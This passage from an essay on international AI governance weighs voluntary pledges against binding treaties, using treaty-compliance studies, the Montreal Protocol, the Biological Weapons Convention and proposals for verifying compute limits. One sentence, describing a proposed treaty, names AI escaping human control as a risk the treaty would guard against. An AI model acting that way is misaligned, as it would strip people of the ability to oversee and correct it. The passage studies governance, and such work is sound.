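| Inspectors already visit for other reasons | Yes, for medium-range missiles | No |

The second and fifth conditions are the most serious obstacles to a limit on AI development, because secret training might bring a decisive lead. The seismic networks that detect nuclear tests would not detect a training run. Another difficulty is that a government that trails in AI would probably want to catch up before agreeing to a halt, just as China and France each insisted on finishing their nuclear tests before they stopped.

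Narrower promises fit the conditions better. For example, the United States and China could each announce that their developers will not publish the weights of models that give amateurs serious help with biological weapons. Both governments have reason to fear terrorists using such a model. Neither would need inspectors to notice a breach, because anyone can see when a company publishes weights. Testers would still have to agree on which models were dangerous. China would give up more, since its companies win users by publishing their best models, so the United States would probably have to move first or offer something in return.

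## Whether binding treaties do better

In 1991 President Bush withdrew tactical nuclear weapons by announcement because a treaty would have taken too long. Supporters of voluntary AI standards can make the same argument, or the stronger claim that a treaty would do no better even if it arrived in time. That claim depends on how much treaties change what governments do, which scholars have disputed since the early 1990s.

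### Why good compliance proves little

American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1993 that governments keep most of their treaty promises most of the time. Governments negotiate the text, so they seldom sign something against their interests. Following a settled rule also saves officials from deciding the question again. When governments do break a treaty, the usual reasons are vague wording or a lack of money, skill or time. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred reporting, technical help and discussion to punishment, an approach close to APEC's but with a legal duty added.

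Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that governments comply because they promise little. The two sides disagreed about what would happen if governments promised more, so both could accept the same compliance figures.

Compliance is also a misleading measure of a treaty's effect because governments choose which treaties to join. Suppose ten countries charge a 10 percent tariff on bicycles. Five already plan to cut it to 5 percent, and the other five plan to keep it. A new treaty requires 5 percent, and the five planning the cut sign it. A few years later every member charges 5 percent and every non-member charges 10, so the treaty appears to have halved its members' tariffs, although they would have made the same cut without it.

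If a sixth country then joins under pressure from its neighbours and cuts its tariff only to 7 percent, compliance falls from 100 percent to 83 percent, but the treaty has now lowered a tariff.

The governments that ratified the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, cut their emissions, but researchers could not attribute the cuts to the protocol (van Elteren, 2026, *Decisions at the end of the world*). The paper also cites research that found little evidence that the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets reduced carbon dioxide emissions in the main industrialised countries.

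### What 224 studies found

The broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. Steven Hoffman, a global health lawyer, and his colleagues went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically, according to his summary for Democracy Without Borders. They included only treaties between more than two countries.

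The researchers converted each result to a z-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty) and pooled the results for six subjects: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including more child labour. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* lists the best performers as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT, the WTO's predecessor), the treaties of the OECD and ASEAN, and the Treaty of Asunción, which created the South American trade bloc Mercosur.

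The researchers also compared four ways of holding governments to a treaty: publishing information, monitoring, hearing complaints, and enforcement through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This weakens the case for both voluntary commitments and binding treaties on AI, because peer review and many treaties provide information and monitoring but no enforcement.

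The evidence that enforcement makes treaties more effective is weaker than it appears. According to Down To Earth, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore rests on two environmental treaties, which may have done well for other reasons.

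A z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the effect's size. A treaty that cut tariffs by half a percentage point, with a standard error of a tenth of a point, scores 5, while one that cut them by ten points, with a standard error of five, scores only 2. The pooled results also depend on how well each study accounts for countries choosing whether to join. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards. If so, some of the apparent harm from these treaties may reflect which governments sign them.

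Critics also question what such scoring measures. *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) describes evaluation as a political process through which a treaty's members learn and hold one another to account. A treaty that looks weak in one decade may improve because its members keep evaluating it, although the prospect of improvement can also become an excuse for never judging it.

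Hoffman's team did not compare treaties with voluntary promises, which is the main gap in the evidence for choosing between them. Raj and Foti (2023) tried something closer to that comparison for the Open Government Partnership, a voluntary programme in which governments write their own reform plans. They found usable completion data for only seven international initiatives and declined to draw strong conclusions. Their figures suggested that the difficulty of the problem mattered a lot. Governments had been very successful at removing lead from petrol, but most of their Paris Agreement pledges had not yet been carried out.

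One result does favour voluntary commitments, since studies found larger effects just after governments signed a treaty than after they ratified it or it took effect. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations may influence governments more than the legal duty does. But governments may also sign when they are about to change their behaviour anyway, in which case the early effect would again reflect who signs and when.

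Trade treaties may do better because of their subject matter rather than their legal force. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* notes that WTO members exchange concessions, so a member hurt by a breach has a reason to bring a claim. Governments have no comparable stake in how another government treats its own citizens. In disarmament, every state has an interest in every other state's compliance, which is why independent inspection matters. A limit on AI development resembles disarmament more than trade.

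### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which blocks radiation that causes skin cancer. At first it required a 50 percent cut in five chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and a freeze on three halons, used in fire extinguishers. The parties tightened it several times and have now phased out about 99 percent of the substances it controls.

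The Montreal Protocol made it expensive to stay out. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later restricted exports to them and trade in products that contained the chemicals. A country that exported refrigerators, for example, stood to lose more sales by staying out as more of its customers joined. Each new member therefore gave the remaining countries more reason to join, which turned a collaboration problem into something like a coordination problem.

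Members also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for their switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for such help.

The industry had substitutes as well. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, announced in 1988 that it would stop production, and a general ban would create a market for its alternatives. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States, the treaty's most important member, about $21 billion and bring benefits of over $1 trillion even if no other country did the same. The United States therefore had reason to make cuts without a treaty, so not all of its cuts can be credited to the treaty.

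Scientists can check compliance by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen again by 2019.

As a side effect, the protocol also led manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, many of which are potent greenhouse gases. Production and use of hydrofluorocarbons rose significantly as a result (du Toit, 2024, *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol*), and in 2016 the members agreed to cut these too. An AI treaty that limited one input, such as computing power, could similarly push developers towards methods it did not cover.

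The trade measures, the money and the substitutes arrived within a few years of one another, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. For AI, the closest equivalent of the trade measures would be refusing advanced chips to countries that stay out of a treaty. This might work against small countries, because a few companies make most of these chips. It would work less well against China, which is building its own chip industry. There is also no harmless substitute for a more capable model.

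### What went wrong with biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, is just as binding. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and has 189 parties. But it has no inspectors, and its members share information voluntarily.

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from defectors, including Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who fled to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

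President Nixon had renounced biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, when the United States had no legal duty to give up its programme. The Soviet Union expanded its own despite a treaty banning it. The American government already had nuclear weapons and doubted that biological ones were worth keeping, and that probably mattered more than whether the commitment was binding.

Negotiators spent several years on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, one reason was concern about companies' proprietary information. AI developers would raise the same concern.

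The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who have confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. Syria still used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and members later suspended some of its rights. Inspections make cheating harder and give others evidence to act on, but they cannot always prevent it.

A treaty without inspections may still be useful. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the Biological Weapons Convention already gives governments a legal basis for making companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Members would only have to clarify that the treaty applies, but according to the article, even that would probably be hard to agree on now.

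The Montreal Protocol has ways to pressure non-members and money for poorer members, and other countries can detect violations from a distance. The Biological Weapons Convention has none of these advantages, and ASEAN's haze agreement has only the last, because the smoke is visible. On this evidence, a binding AI treaty without inspections or consequences for violations would probably do little better than a voluntary declaration.

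### The AI treaties on offer

Most international texts on AI are not binding. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 AI documents by international and European bodies, and only the EU's AI Act was a regulation.

The only broad treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and requires countries that join to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply it to public authorities, but for private companies they can apply the same obligations or take other suitable measures. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU says it will meet this requirement through its AI Act. The convention sets no test or safety threshold for frontier models and lets governments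 exempt national security.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth (Council of Europe). It still needs four more, at least three of them from member states, since the EU is not one. If the last of these came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

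On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. Governments could probably agree on a short declaration in that time, but a binding text with independent oversight would be much harder, particularly while the United States rejects global governance of AI.

Researchers have drafted more demanding agreements, most of which would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how such a limit should end, assuming that NATO's members and China sign it. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties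 had not agreed on conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse.

A country could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to catch up, members would have time to respond before it could use them.

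Older treaties have similar exits. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal over extraordinary events. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required a government to give two years' notice before leaving. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936.

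Withdrawal clauses that require notice remove much of the gain from leaving a treaty. In the repeated dilemma described earlier, a government profits by racing while others are still holding back. If it gives four months' notice, the others can prepare to start racing on the same day. A government that wants a head start would do better to stay in and cheat, so a treaty depends more on detecting cheating than on making exit difficult.

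Finke also points out that if developers expect the limit to lapse on its end date, they can spend the last year preparing for a burst of training.

### How one government could check another

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. They would start by tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, because developers can train one model across many small data centres and a secret data centre may be hard to find. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could record where each chip goes when it leaves the factory.

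Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours a month, and a forbidden training run needs 20 million. Inspectors check the operator's log and confirm that 90 percent of the chip-hours went to answering users' questions. The unconfirmed 7.2 million are too few for the forbidden run, but after three months they add up to 21.6 million, which is enough. Inspectors would need to confirm more of the work or follow it closely enough to rule out a run spread over several months.

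| Way of checking | What it needs | Readiness, as estimated in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centres, with cameras | Access for foreign inspectors | Could start at once |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Protection for those who speak | Strong precedent in other fields |
| Chips that report their own location | Chips that resist tampering | Needs better chip security |
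| Slow connections between groups of chips, so they can answer users but not train together | Physical access and small changes to equipment | Probably feasible with existing technology |
| Re-running samples of the logged work | A data centre that both sides trust | Difficult |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Design, testing and fitting | Design and testing in under two years |

Scher and Thiergart concluded that verifying compliance with many kinds of agreement was probably feasible, even at short notice, but only with strong political support and some cooperation from the country under inspection. Most of the technical methods needed years of research. On-site inspections can partly replace them, since an inspector in the building can learn much of what a tamper-proof chip would report. Neither the United States nor China has offered such access.

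The record of weapons inspections suggests whistleblowers deserve more attention than they usually get. Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work. A large AI training run needs many skilled people, some of whom might object to breaking a treaty. But Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the Soviet insiders, defected some 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and an AI treaty would need whistleblowers to come forward within weeks or months.

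These methods would help a voluntary agreement as much as a treaty. The two presidents could each publicly invite the other's inspectors, although governments usually want a written bargain before they admit foreign officials to their most valuable facilities.

### Whether a treaty would arrive in time

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, show that negotiations slow down as more countries take part. The 19 countries negotiating in 1947 took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut, while the 125 parties to the Uruguay Round took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Ratification adds to the delay.

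| Agreement | Talks began | Text agreed | In force | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 5 |
| Limited ban on nuclear tests | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 |
| Uruguay Round | September 1986 | April 1994 | January 1995 | 8 |
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 10 |
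| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12½ |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2022 | May 2024 | Not yet | Over 4 so far |

The two-year figure for the Montreal Protocol understates how long the work took, because governments had begun discussing the ozone layer several years earlier. Some agreements stall even after governments adopt them, such as the 2005 annex on liability for environmental damage in Antarctica, which has still not taken effect.

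Voluntary agreements are faster to make than binding treaties, but they can take longer to produce results. Gorbachev answered Bush's 1991 nuclear pledges in eight days, and APEC's leaders adopted the Bogor Goals in one meeting. But the Bogor Goals gave industrialised members 16 years to comply and developing members 26. Under the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty, industrialised countries ended nearly all CFC production within nine years of signing.

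Whether a treaty could take effect in time depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally gave a 65 percent chance that "Minimal AGI", roughly AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, would arrive before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, put the median date for full automation at 2040. If treaty talks began in January 2027 and went as fast as Montreal's, the treaty would take effect in early 2029, probably too late on Legg's forecast but about a decade before Erdil's median date. At Kyoto's pace it would take effect in late 2036, only a few years before Erdil's date.

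A treaty limiting AI development mainly needs the United States and China, and two countries can negotiate faster than 125. Governments can also save time by applying a treaty provisionally before they ratify it, as they did with the GATT from 1948 until the WTO replaced it. The claim that any treaty would come too late is therefore plausible only if AI is forecast to advance quickly. On the shortest forecasts, a voluntary method with distant deadlines would also be too late.

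### Stepping stones or substitutes

Governments could make voluntary promises now and turn them into a treaty later. Supporters argue that voluntary rules let governments test what works, build trust and discover the costs before they accept a legal duty. Opponents argue that promises reduce the pressure for a law, and that governments that dislike binding rules make promises for that reason.

Trade in dangerous chemicals followed the path supporters describe, from voluntary commitments to a treaty. In 1989 two UN agencies set up a voluntary system under which exporters would not ship certain pesticides and industrial chemicals to a country that had refused them. Most governments took part, and in 1998 they turned the system into a treaty, the Rotterdam Convention, which took effect in 2004. Nixon's 1969 announcement came before the Biological Weapons Convention, and APEC's support for free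 trade in computers came before the Information Technology Agreement. In AI, parts of companies' voluntary promises have become law in Europe and California.

A framework treaty can serve the same purpose. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research on the ozone layer without requiring any cuts, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Members of the 2003 tobacco treaty took longer, adopting a protocol on smuggling in 2012 that took effect in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

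Antarctica provides the best evidence for opponents of voluntary commitments. Since 1995, the governments that manage the continent have been able to adopt binding Measures or advisory Resolutions at their regular meetings. Van Elteren traced how their later decisions changed earlier ones up to 2025. Measures were amended, replaced or cancelled 243 times, 239 of them by another Measure. None of the 174 Resolutions became a Measure.

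This does not prove that the Resolutions prevented binding rules. About 97 percent of the Measures concern particular sites, such as protected areas, so governments may have used Resolutions for subjects on which they would never have accepted binding rules. Decisions also need consensus. In 2026 nearly all the governments wanted special protection for the emperor penguin, but China blocked it with Russia's support.

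In climate policy, voluntary targets replaced binding ones when the Paris Agreement succeeded the Kyoto Protocol, though few countries still wanted binding ones. Cihon and colleagues cite an American-led climate partnership in the Asia-Pacific that obtained non-binding commitments from countries without Kyoto targets. Some observers thought it helped by getting around the deadlock in the UN talks.

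When voluntary rules became treaties, the governments already following them mostly wanted others to do the same, and gave up little by making the rules binding. Where promises took the place of a treaty, the governments that mattered most did not want to be bound. Shared tests for AI could easily follow the same path as the chemicals system, and so could a ban on publishing the most dangerous model weights, if China agreed to it. A limit on development would have to bind the United States and China, and a vague promise of guardrails would let both say they had dealt with the matter.
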